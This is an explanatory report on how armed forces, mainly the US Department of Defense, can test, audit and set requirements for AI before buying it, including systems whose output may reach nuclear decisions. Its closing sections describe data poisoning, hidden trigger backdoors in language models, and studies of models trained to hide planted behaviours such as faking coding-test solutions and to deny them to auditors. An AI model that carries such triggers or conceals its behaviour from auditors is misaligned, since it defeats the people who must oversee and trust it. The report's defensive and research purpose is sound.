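# Testing military AI before purchase: audits, red-teaming, stress tests and systems that feed nuclear decisions

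## What armed forces are buying and how it can reach a nuclear decision

An armed force tests an AI system before accepting it, to check that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Defence officials call this testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Its methods were developed for aircraft, missiles and vehicles. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain why these methods transfer badly to AI. A conventional machine gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can measure a result, repeat it and verify it. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and engineers often cannot explain how it got from an input to an output. Simulations and field trials give only a partial picture of how it may fail.

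Most of the public evidence concerns the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the present administration calls the Department of War. DoD buys AI for many purposes, and some of these systems may produce output that informs a decision about nuclear weapons. Errors in that output could be disastrous, and testers have no data from a real nuclear missile attack.

### Three kinds of purchase

A narrow recognition model does one job, such as finding vehicles in drone footage. Project Maven, DoD's best-known AI programme, began this way in 2017. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, describes analysts of that period searching video frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly. Testing such a model is fairly simple in principle. People and the model label the same images, and testers count the disagreements.

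Autonomous functions in weapons let a machine carry out part of its task without an operator. Goussac and Boulanin recount that Ukraine has used drones that can conduct part of an attack on their own, because Russian jamming disrupts the radio links and navigation that remote-controlled drones depend on. Testers have to fly such drones with the jamming switched on, because checking their outputs against an answer key is not enough. Much of DoD's spending on AI and autonomy goes to this kind of equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* puts the budget line for fiscal year 2026 at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft, $1.7 billion for maritime systems and $1.2 billion for supporting software.

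General-purpose language models, the most capable of which are called frontier models, draft, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. Armed forces want them for office work and for decision support, in which software gathers, summarises or recommends and a person decides. In July 2025 four US companies signed contracts with DoD worth up to $200 million each, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho). DoD's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, opened that December with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added to the portal in August 2026.

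The important difference for testers, as a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks points out, is that narrow systems do one task and stay fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and keep changing. One test before fielding is therefore no longer enough. Purchases also mix the categories, because AI is usually bought as part of something else, and a single weapon system may combine pattern recognition, navigation and decision support.

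### The Maven Smart System

Maven is now such a mixture. Google, the original contractor, withdrew after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and flags possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action, including which munitions to use, according to Cameron Stanley, head of DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Claude, a language model from Anthropic, was added to the system in late 2024, and users could query Maven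 in ordinary language.

Maven has grown quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the May 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A senior official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The contract ceiling rose from $480 million to $1.3 billion within a year, and NATO bought a version in March 2025. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September 2026.

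The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley said Maven helped them do this. However, the total counts every target struck, whether or not Maven proposed it, and DoD and Palantir declined to comment to AFP on Maven's performance. In the latest public accuracy figures, which War on the Rocks dates to 2024, Maven was much less accurate than human analysts.

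Accounts differ on what the language model did. The Washington Post reported, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helped other modules work together and did not itself recommend targets. If Claude is an interface, testers need to know whether it accurately relays what the other models found, but if it ranks targets, they need to know how good the ranking is.

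In September 2026, after DoD and Anthropic fell out over limits on use, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and that its users were working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The human role may change too. DoD says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, DoD envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A tool that DoD buys today for decision support could therefore come to operate more autonomously, perhaps without a new purchase.

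### The vendors cleared for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, notes that SpaceX now includes xAI. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

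The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists broad purposes: synthesising data, improving situational awareness and supporting decisions in complex operations. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how DoD would use the tools. Some of the companies were still finalising terms on the day of the announcement, which mentions no test results. Clearance here means permission to deploy, and does not show that a model is in use or has passed any test.

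### The vocabulary of testing

Take a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images. A buyer can examine it in several ways.

- An audit is an examination of the model, its data, its records and its supplier against stated criteria. An auditor might ask where the training images came from and who labelled them.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets the buyer measure and compare systems. Ten thousand labelled images would do, with a point for each launcher found and a penalty for each false alarm.
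- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as an adversary. A red team might repaint a lorry until the model calls it a launcher.
- A stress test puts the system under conditions worse than, or different from, those it was built for, such as snow when every training image came from a desert.
- A developmental test checks whether the system meets its specification. If the contract demands 95 launchers found out of 100 in clear weather, engineers count them.
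- An operational test checks whether typical users can do their mission with the system in realistic conditions. Ordinary analysts use it on a night shift with their usual workload, and evaluators judge the reports they produce.

A model can pass the developmental test and fail the operational one, for example by finding its 95 launchers but raising so many false alarms that analysts stop looking at its output. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads DoD's independent office for operational testing, while CDAO is responsible for AI assurance.

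### Where a test can still stop a purchase

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military procurement into six phases. A test's influence on the purchase in each phase depends on whether the buyer can still withdraw, and at what cost.

| Phase | What the buyer does | Can a test stop the purchase? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assessment of operational requirements | Decides what its forces need and cannot do now | Indirectly: a trial may show that existing equipment is good enough |
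| 2. Specification of technical requirements | Writes down what the system must do | Not yet, but a vague requirement weakens every later test |
| 3. Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders | Surveys the market and invites bids | Yes, and cheaply: the buyer can demand a demonstration first |
| 4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Compares bids and picks a winner | Yes: a bidder that fails can lose the contract |
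| 5. Contract and delivery management | Receives the system and accepts or refuses it | Yes, if the contract gives the buyer the right to refuse |
| 6. Review | Looks back at how the system has done | Too late for this purchase, but not for a renewal |

The fifth phase is the buyer's last real chance to reject the system, but it works only if the contract sets an acceptance threshold, the measured result below which the buyer refuses the system. By then the buyer has spent money and made plans around delivery, so rejecting the system is far more expensive and disruptive than it would have been after a failed benchmark in the fourth phase.

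This description fits a truck better than a language model. Goussac and Boulanin note that for AI the phases often run at the same time and repeat. Some suppliers also sell AI as a continuously updated service instead of a finished product, so the question of whether to accept the system comes up again with each significant update.

DoD has also shortened the time for testing. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to a War on the Rocks commentary. The commentary also says that DOT&E lost roughly half its staff in 2025. It argues for more testing capacity, but if those facts are right, DoD has fewer people and less time for testing at the gates in the fourth and fifth phases.

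### AI inside nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warning and direction. The American one has over 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo. Its functions are easier to follow than its parts:

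- Warning: satellites and radars detect a possible launch.
- Assessment: operators judge whether the signal is a real attack and what it threatens.
- Planning: staffs prepare the options from which a president might choose.
- Conferencing: a secure call joins the president with commanders and advisers.
- Transmission of orders: the network carries a decision to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, in a form they can authenticate.

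AI has visibly advanced furthest in early warning. According to the memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls today's systems semi-automated because they detect and track possible launches while human operators interpret the results. Agahi also reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. This software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi does not claim that the software works yet.

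Most of the uses Agahi describes for assessment are proposals. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also spot odd readings from a faulty sensor, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's office for adopting commercial technology, has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi seems right that detecting a launch is a narrower problem than deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack.

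The public sources cited here describe only ambitions for using AI in planning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, told a 2024 conference that AI could improve decision-making, integrate nuclear and conventional operations and speed data-sharing with allies. He also wanted research into the cascading risks. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes decision-support tools in NC3 as a future possibility. It gives no example of AI in conferencing or in transmitting orders, and mentions only that AI may reach "other subsystems" as confidence grows.

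### The indirect route

AI can also influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Suppose that, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed state, a recognition model mislabels a column of lorries as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst with only a few minutes to check accepts the label. A language model summarises her report with forty others and drops the word "possible". A staff officer copies the summary into a briefing, and a commander repeats it to the president during the conference call. When an ambiguous radar warning arrives, the president assesses it believing that the other side is dispersing its missiles, a belief that began with software bought for conventional targeting.

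This invented example illustrates indirect input, which is output from a system outside NC3 that can still shape what a nuclear decision-maker is told. US policy requires a person to act to carry out any nuclear decision, but that offers little protection here because a person does decide in the example.

Part of the mechanism has appeared in conventional war. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One. Officials blamed human error, not new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. The strike is therefore weak evidence that AI fails, but better evidence that the people meant to catch an out-of-date record can miss it. Defense One attributes this to targeting that moved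 faster than staff could verify.

The two routes may already run close together. Tom's Hardware reports that every US combatant command uses Maven, and STRATCOM is one of them. If that is right, the headquarters that directs the nuclear forces has a conventional targeting platform available, though the report does not show that anyone there uses it for nuclear work. The fusion of nuclear and conventional operations that Cotton described would bring the two routes even closer. Officials who buy a targeting tool will normally test it for targeting. Unless someone traces where its output goes before they write the requirement, they are unlikely to test it for the nuclear briefings that output may reach.

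## Setting requirements that a test can fail

Suppose a military headquarters runs a round-the-clock watch floor. One officer receives reports from missile-warning satellites and radars, intercepted communications and imagery analysts, and in a crisis they arrive faster than she can read them. The headquarters asks for software that merges the reports into a one-page summary. This warning-summary tool is the kind of decision-support system whose output could feed into a nuclear decision.

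The headquarters should first ask whether it needs AI at all. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to consider whether some other approach would do the same job. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a prescreening guide that helps DoD project leaders decide whether generative AI suits their needs. On this watch floor, the alternative might be a second officer or simple software that only sorts reports by time and source. The sorting software would save less time, but it could not lose a report by paraphrasing it.

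### Why "reliable" cannot be tested

If the headquarters does want AI, it has to turn "help the officer understand the situation sooner" into a requirement that a tool can fail. General principles don't do this. DoD's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two engineers could read the same hundred summaries, find errors in the same three, and disagree about whether the tool is reliable. Neither would be wrong, because nobody has said which errors matter or how many are too many. Goussac and Boulanin therefore recommend that buyers translate such principles into acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols before inviting bids.

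The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, defines AI as reliable if its behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria, but each project has to supply the criteria. The directive also separates reliability from robustness, which concerns inputs outside the intended design, and from security. For the warning-summary tool, three different tests would check how often it errs on ordinary reports, what it does with a garbled or half-transmitted one, and whether an enemy can manipulate it.

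Most of what "responsible" means can be written as requirements that an inspector can check. For example, the headquarters might have to name an officer who answers for the tool's use and keep a log of every summary, its source reports and the software version. A tester could then give an investigator a month-old summary and see whether she can reconstruct within an hour how the tool produced it. But no test can settle whether an officer should rely on a machine's summary during a nuclear alarm.

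### A specification for the warning-summary tool

A testable requirement for the tool needs six parts. The figures here are illustrative and come from no military source.

- **Intended use:** the tool summarises incoming reports for the watch officer, who can open every original.
- **Excluded uses:** nobody forwards a summary outside the watch floor as an assessment, and no other software takes it as input.
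- **Operating conditions:** the tool handles up to 60 reports an hour, in English, from a listed set of sensors and agencies, including reports that arrive late, twice or incomplete.
- **Error types:** an omission is a summary that leaves out a report contradicting its main conclusion. A false "attack" summary states or implies that an attack is under way when the reports do not support it.
- **Acceptance thresholds:** the tool makes an omission in at most 1 case in 1,000 and produces a false "attack" summary in at most 1 case in 10,000.
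- **Required evidence:** the supplier delivers its own test results, and the buyer runs an independent test on cases that the supplier has never seen.

Each case consists of one set of reports and the tool's summary of it. Testers need an answer key, so suppose three experienced watch officers read the reports without the summary and agree on what they show.

The thresholds remain ambiguous until the buyer specifies which cases count. Suppose 1 case in 50 contains a contradicting report. If testers counted omissions across all cases, a tool could omit 1 in 20 of those reports and still pass, since 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000. The omission threshold should therefore apply only to cases that contain a contradicting report. For the same reason, the false-attack threshold should apply only to cases where the officers find no attack.

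A supplier could also meet both thresholds with a useless tool. Software that never reported an attack would raise no false alarms, and software that pasted in every report would omit nothing. The buyer therefore needs to set a limit on missed attacks and restrict the tool's output to one page.

The false-attack threshold tests only whether the tool interprets its inputs correctly. If a faulty radar produces a convincing missile track, the tool may report an attack that is not happening, as the three officers would have done. Preventing that error depends on the whole warning system, so that system needs its own requirement. In *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, experts convened in an unofficial international dialogue recommend testing both the tool and the whole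 system.

If the watch floor handles 20 cases a day, almost all of them without an attack, a tool that only just meets the false-attack threshold would produce a false "attack" summary about once every 500 days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what other checks come between the summary and a decision. A buyer can set a stricter threshold, but showing that a tool meets it would take more trials, and the current threshold already requires tens of thousands.

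Another way to choose a threshold is to start from present performance. Where AI replaces or supplements an existing method, the UK Ministry of Defence requires project teams to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, teams may try to show that the AI is at least equivalent overall. This is sensible, but it works only if someone has measured how often watch officers miss contradictions today. Even when error rates are equal, the kinds of error can differ. A tired officer may overlook almost any report, whereas a model may miss the same sort of report every time, on every watch floor that uses it.

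In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement through more detailed ones to the code that fulfils it, and back again. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that they often cannot do this with machine learning, because the model learns its behaviour from data. Teams must instead show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. They must also specify the operating context, including how training and test data are distributed. For the warning-summary tool, that means stating what share of cases should contain contradictions, late reports or faulty sensors.

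### One model, several thresholds

An armed force may use one language model to write many kinds of summary, and an omission matters much more in some than in others. The limits in this table are again illustrative.

| Use | Worst likely result of an omission | Chance to undo it | Limit on omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digest of vehicle maintenance reports | A unit orders the wrong part | Weeks, and the unit can return the part | 1 in 50 |
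| Weekly intelligence summary | Staff misjudge where an enemy's forces are | Days, and later reports may correct it | 1 in 200 |
| File on a proposed target | Forces strike the wrong building | Hours before the strike, none after it | 1 in 500 |
| Missile-warning summary | Leaders believe an attack is under way and may respond with nuclear weapons | Minutes before a launch, none after it | 1 in 1,000 |

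The second column gives the consequence and the third gives the reversibility, which depends on whether people can undo the harm and whether they have time to notice the error. A single accuracy score for the model would show neither, and no one threshold could suit the broad purposes in DoD's classified-network agreements.

Uses can also differ in which error matters more. A model that finds missile launchers in satellite images scores each object, and someone chooses the score above which it raises an alert. Analysts searching a large desert may want a low cut-off, because they can discard false alarms. Officers choosing targets need a higher one. The same model therefore needs different requirements for each use.

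The UK Ministry of Defence classifies each use of AI by the impact and likelihood of its ethical risks, and the rating determines who must approve it. The service or organisation concerned approves uses with minor or moderate risks. Those with major risks go to defence-wide oversight bodies, and those with critical risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

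This is a reasonable way to direct senior attention, but it has two weaknesses for a warning tool. When failures are rare, their likelihood is what the buyer knows least about, so an optimistic guess could put a catastrophic risk in a lower class. The ministry also bases approval on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For the warning-summary tool, the main safeguard is an officer who checks the originals, but she has the tool because she lacks time to read them. It would be safer to set the class by consequence and reversibility alone, and to require tests to show that failure is unlikely.

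A class holds only for the stated use. The CNAS practices call for a rigorous search for hazards before a system moves to a new operational context. But a system's output can reach a new context indirectly, without anyone deciding to move the system. The UK Ministry of Defence partly addresses this by requiring documents and images made with AI to be labelled as such. It also exempts common office tools from the directive where the resulting material carries low risk, which assumes that staff know where the material will end up.

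### The assurance case

Test results need an accompanying argument, called an assurance case, that explains why they show a tool is acceptable. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's defence science laboratory, Dstl, describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from several parties, and structuring it in a logical argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for DoD built on assurance cases. Its lead authors work at CDAO and at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In this process, the overall claim for any system is that, within its defined scope, it will do what it should without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service.

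For the warning-summary tool, the overall claim might be that officers on this watch floor can use this version alongside the original reports without an unacceptable risk of being misled about an attack. A short case for it could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool omits a contradicting report in at most 1 case in 1,000 | The test cases resemble those the watch floor receives, so the error rate should carry over | Results on unseen cases, marked against the three officers' answers | The cases come from exercises and past false alarms, not from a real attack |
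| The tool produces a false "attack" summary in at most 1 case in 10,000 | A filter blocks the word "attack" unless a source report contains it, and tests show that few errors get past the filter | Test results and an inspection of the filter | The tool may imply an attack in other words, and most test cases are variations on a few hundred originals |
| The officer catches most remaining errors in time | Each sentence links to its source, and she has time to open the links | Trials in which ordinary crews receive summaries with planted errors | After months of accurate summaries, officers may stop opening the links |
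| The tool in service is the one that passed | The headquarters controls every change and repeats the tests after it | Version records and a test report for each version | The supplier may alter the underlying model without notice |

The argument column is the easiest to neglect. Suppose the tool omits only one contradicting report in 5,000 test cases. If the exercise writers made every contradiction obvious, this seemingly excellent result is weak evidence of how the tool will handle real reports, in which a contradiction may be a single hedged phrase. The claim may then be false even though the evidence is sound.

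Engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on managing such doubts, recommends recording the reasons for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. The reasons matter most when someone dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can use them to check the dismissal. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. If the supplier said it was 99% confident in the tool, the buyer should ask how it had dealt with each doubt in the table.

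Testers can address some doubts by writing more original cases, repeating the crew trial after six months of use, and insisting on notice of every model change. But more testing of this kind will not produce data from a real attack. The buyer can restrict the tool to routine periods, though this removes much of its value. Otherwise, an official can openly accept the doubt and sign for it, or the buyer can refuse the tool. The UK Ministry of Defence requires refusal when an AI system is so difficult to assure that the risk is too great.

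An assurance case also brings together work that offices usually do separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a security team might test for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither notices that a doctored input could make the robot move dangerously. On the watch floor, one team might check who can log in and another might count errors, while nobody asks what happens if an enemy plants a false report.

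The method has limits. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports workshops with industry and other stakeholders, found that objective criteria for accepting a case are hard to set. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, and they need expertise in both safety and data science. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of performance or risk, and they leave it to the system's developers to establish the criteria by which others judge it. This is risky if the developer is also the seller, because it may choose thresholds that its tool already meets. The buyer should set the thresholds before anyone sees a result.

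### Whether anyone has to do this

JSP 936 is the only binding document discussed here that applies to a tool of this kind, and it mainly binds the ministry's own staff. It covers people who set requirements, run projects, conduct trials and use the systems. It affects suppliers indirectly, because staff must require them to demonstrate their competence and, where they use third-party software, to justify confidence in the result.

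In the directive, "must" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. Teams must define performance targets and demonstrate that they have met them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. But the directive only recommends that teams state, for each requirement, how they will demonstrate it and what counts as acceptable performance, so a project could comply with targets that are hard to test. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk, and the cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

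Outside assessments suggest that practice still lags behind the directive. A June 2026 paper by Cockburn and Farrow, summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that contracts do not yet contain concrete terms for the monitoring and renewed assurance that the directive demands.

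The CNAS practices are voluntary. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 of them after nearly two years of discussion, although their governments share little about military testing. The practices include setting test requirements from the start of design, using clear performance measures and testing unusual cases. Test plans should also identify possible catastrophic errors and ways to prevent, detect and remedy them, especially in strategic command and control. A false "attack" summary would plainly be one such error. The experts set no error rates, and they leave governments to consider whether to make any of the practices binding.

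Goussac and Boulanin also only make recommendations, including that states publish what they expect of suppliers so that companies can design for it from the start. They also describe a binding American rule, DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing and senior approval. But the directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not cover a tool that only summarises reports.

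*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by a fellow in one of its programmes, proposes safety benchmarks for DoD more broadly. According to the memo, DoD has no standardised, enforceable ones for AI. It recommends that CDAO standardise safety thresholds across the procurement cycle and test models before awarding a contract. Suggested measures include accuracy on the specific task, performance under stress, vulnerability to manipulation and delay in fast-moving decisions. These would be useful headings for a specification, but the memo gives no figures, so DoD would still have to set limits, such as how many omitted reports are too many.

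## Auditing the model, its data and its supplier

Suppose a software company offers the headquarters a warning-summary tool and says the tool meets both thresholds. A test covers only the cases the testers thought of, while an audit also examines what the tool consists of and who made it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats test results as one type of audit evidence, alongside logs, data, documentation and development records. The auditor weighs all of this evidence against a specific claim, here that the tool omits a contradicting report in at most 1 case in 1,000. The best time to audit is while the headquarters is still comparing bids.

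### From the parts list to the claimed results

The auditor first lists every component and the firm behind it. The company selling the tool probably did not train the model inside it. In this example, the seller licensed a language model from a frontier developer, paid a subcontractor to write 5,000 sample summaries for tuning, and added a searchable database of past reports. It rents servers from a cloud provider. A fault or a hostile insider at any of these firms could affect the summaries. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, call for an AI bill of materials, which adds a model's datasets and training settings to the usual list of software parts.

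A seller has some legal reason to fill in this list honestly. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from firms that made false claims for payment. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that a contractor may face such a case if it licenses a commercial model, calls it "proprietary" and bills for development it never did. Misrepresenting the origin of training data carries a similar risk. However, the threat of a lawsuit does little when a seller truthfully says it doesn't know where the developer got its data.

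Next, the auditor traces the data. The 5,000 sample summaries are few enough to read. The auditor can ask who wrote them, check that they include none of the buyer's test cases, and compare them with the operating conditions in the specification. If the samples contain only blunt contradictions, the tool has had little chance to learn to preserve hedged ones. The developer's original training data is far too large to read, so the auditor has to rely on records of its sources, collection dates and filtering.

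DoD's rules give buyers limited help with this step. Lugo and Davis followed an imaginary AI programme through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, DoD's main route for buying software, and compared it with a conventional software programme. The core guidance gave weak or no direction on governing training data and tracing models. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to find and interpret them.

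A newer DoD instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a record of models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The requirement applies to AI used to generate or test software, so a coding assistant that helped write the tool's menus would have to appear in the record, but the language model that writes the summaries might not.

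The third step is to examine the development and security records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading developers, lists what an auditor might request, including a model's checkpoint history, training procedures, internal evaluation results and earlier audit reports. The auditor can see which problems earlier audits found and ask for proof that they were fixed. For security, the auditor needs to know who can alter the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and whether anyone has done so without permission.

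Then the auditor tries to reproduce the supplier's results. If the supplier reports one omission in 5,000 cases, the auditor needs the cases, prompts, software settings, scoring rules and original outputs to rerun the whole test. If the number comes out the same, the auditor checks the scoring next. An automatic grader might pass any summary that mentions the contradicting report, even if the summary leaves out the contradiction. Developers' published system cards cannot replace this work because they describe a general model, and the tool adds its own tuning and database. A successful rerun shows only that the supplier measured its claim honestly, so the buyer still needs to test the tool on unseen cases.

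### What each level of access allows

The last step is to inspect the model itself, and how far the auditor gets depends on what the supplier hands over.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Error rates on chosen cases, and whether rewording a report changes the summary | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tries, and usually proof of which version is answering |
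| Queries, logs and fine-tuning | Also what the tool received in earlier use, which past reports it retrieved, and how readily the model learns a suspect behaviour | The model's internal computations |
| Weights | Also whether the delivered file is the audited one, what happens inside the model as it reads a report, and some signs of hidden triggers | Where the training data came from, unless the developer supplies records |

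People often call these levels black-, grey- and white-box access, but they disagree about the middle one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as access to logs, system prompts and records of the model's actions, the kind of material an organisation running someone else's model would hold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it as fine-tuning and limited access to the model's internal states. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore leave the auditor without the logs or without the ability to fine-tune, so the buyer should list the items it wants.

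Auditors also need more than access. As its title suggests, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access as one variable among several. An auditor who has a large model's weights but no machine able to run it can do little more than confirm that the file is the right one.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The planted material may create a hidden trigger, or backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase, topic or format appears in its input. In the warning-summary tool, a trigger might make the model drop any report that contradicts an attack warning. The enemy would still have to get the trigger into the tool's input. Some of the watch floor's reports are intercepted communications, so the enemy could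 transmit the phrase and hope that an analyst quotes it.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger phrase by chance. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a million random queries would cover one in a million of them.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger,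 then gibberish. They then checked whether the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The team found the same pattern when it tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

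The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a model might need more examples to learn to omit one kind of report. The largest model tested was probably much smaller than the frontier models that armed forces now buy. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The results suggest that poisoning may take little effort to attempt, but they are not evidence that any particular model on the market contains a backdoor.

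The experiments by Souly and colleagues show that an auditor would learn little by sampling the training data. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 155 million of them. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. It makes more sense to ask where the data came from and who could change it, and to read the tuning data in full. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though there is less research on how feasible this is.

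### Do audits find planted behaviour?

Audits sometimes find hidden behaviours, but researchers have made models that defeat most attempts. In the broadest public test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

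The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using only ordinary chat and 58.0% using the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text outside its usual chat format. The agent did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. On those models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

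Tools that use the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and lowered it slightly on models given the stronger training against confessing. Part of the problem was how the investigator agent used them. In one case, a tool showed internal features related to programming contests, which pointed to the planted habit of faking solutions to coding tests. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, though a more capable one might have followed the clue.

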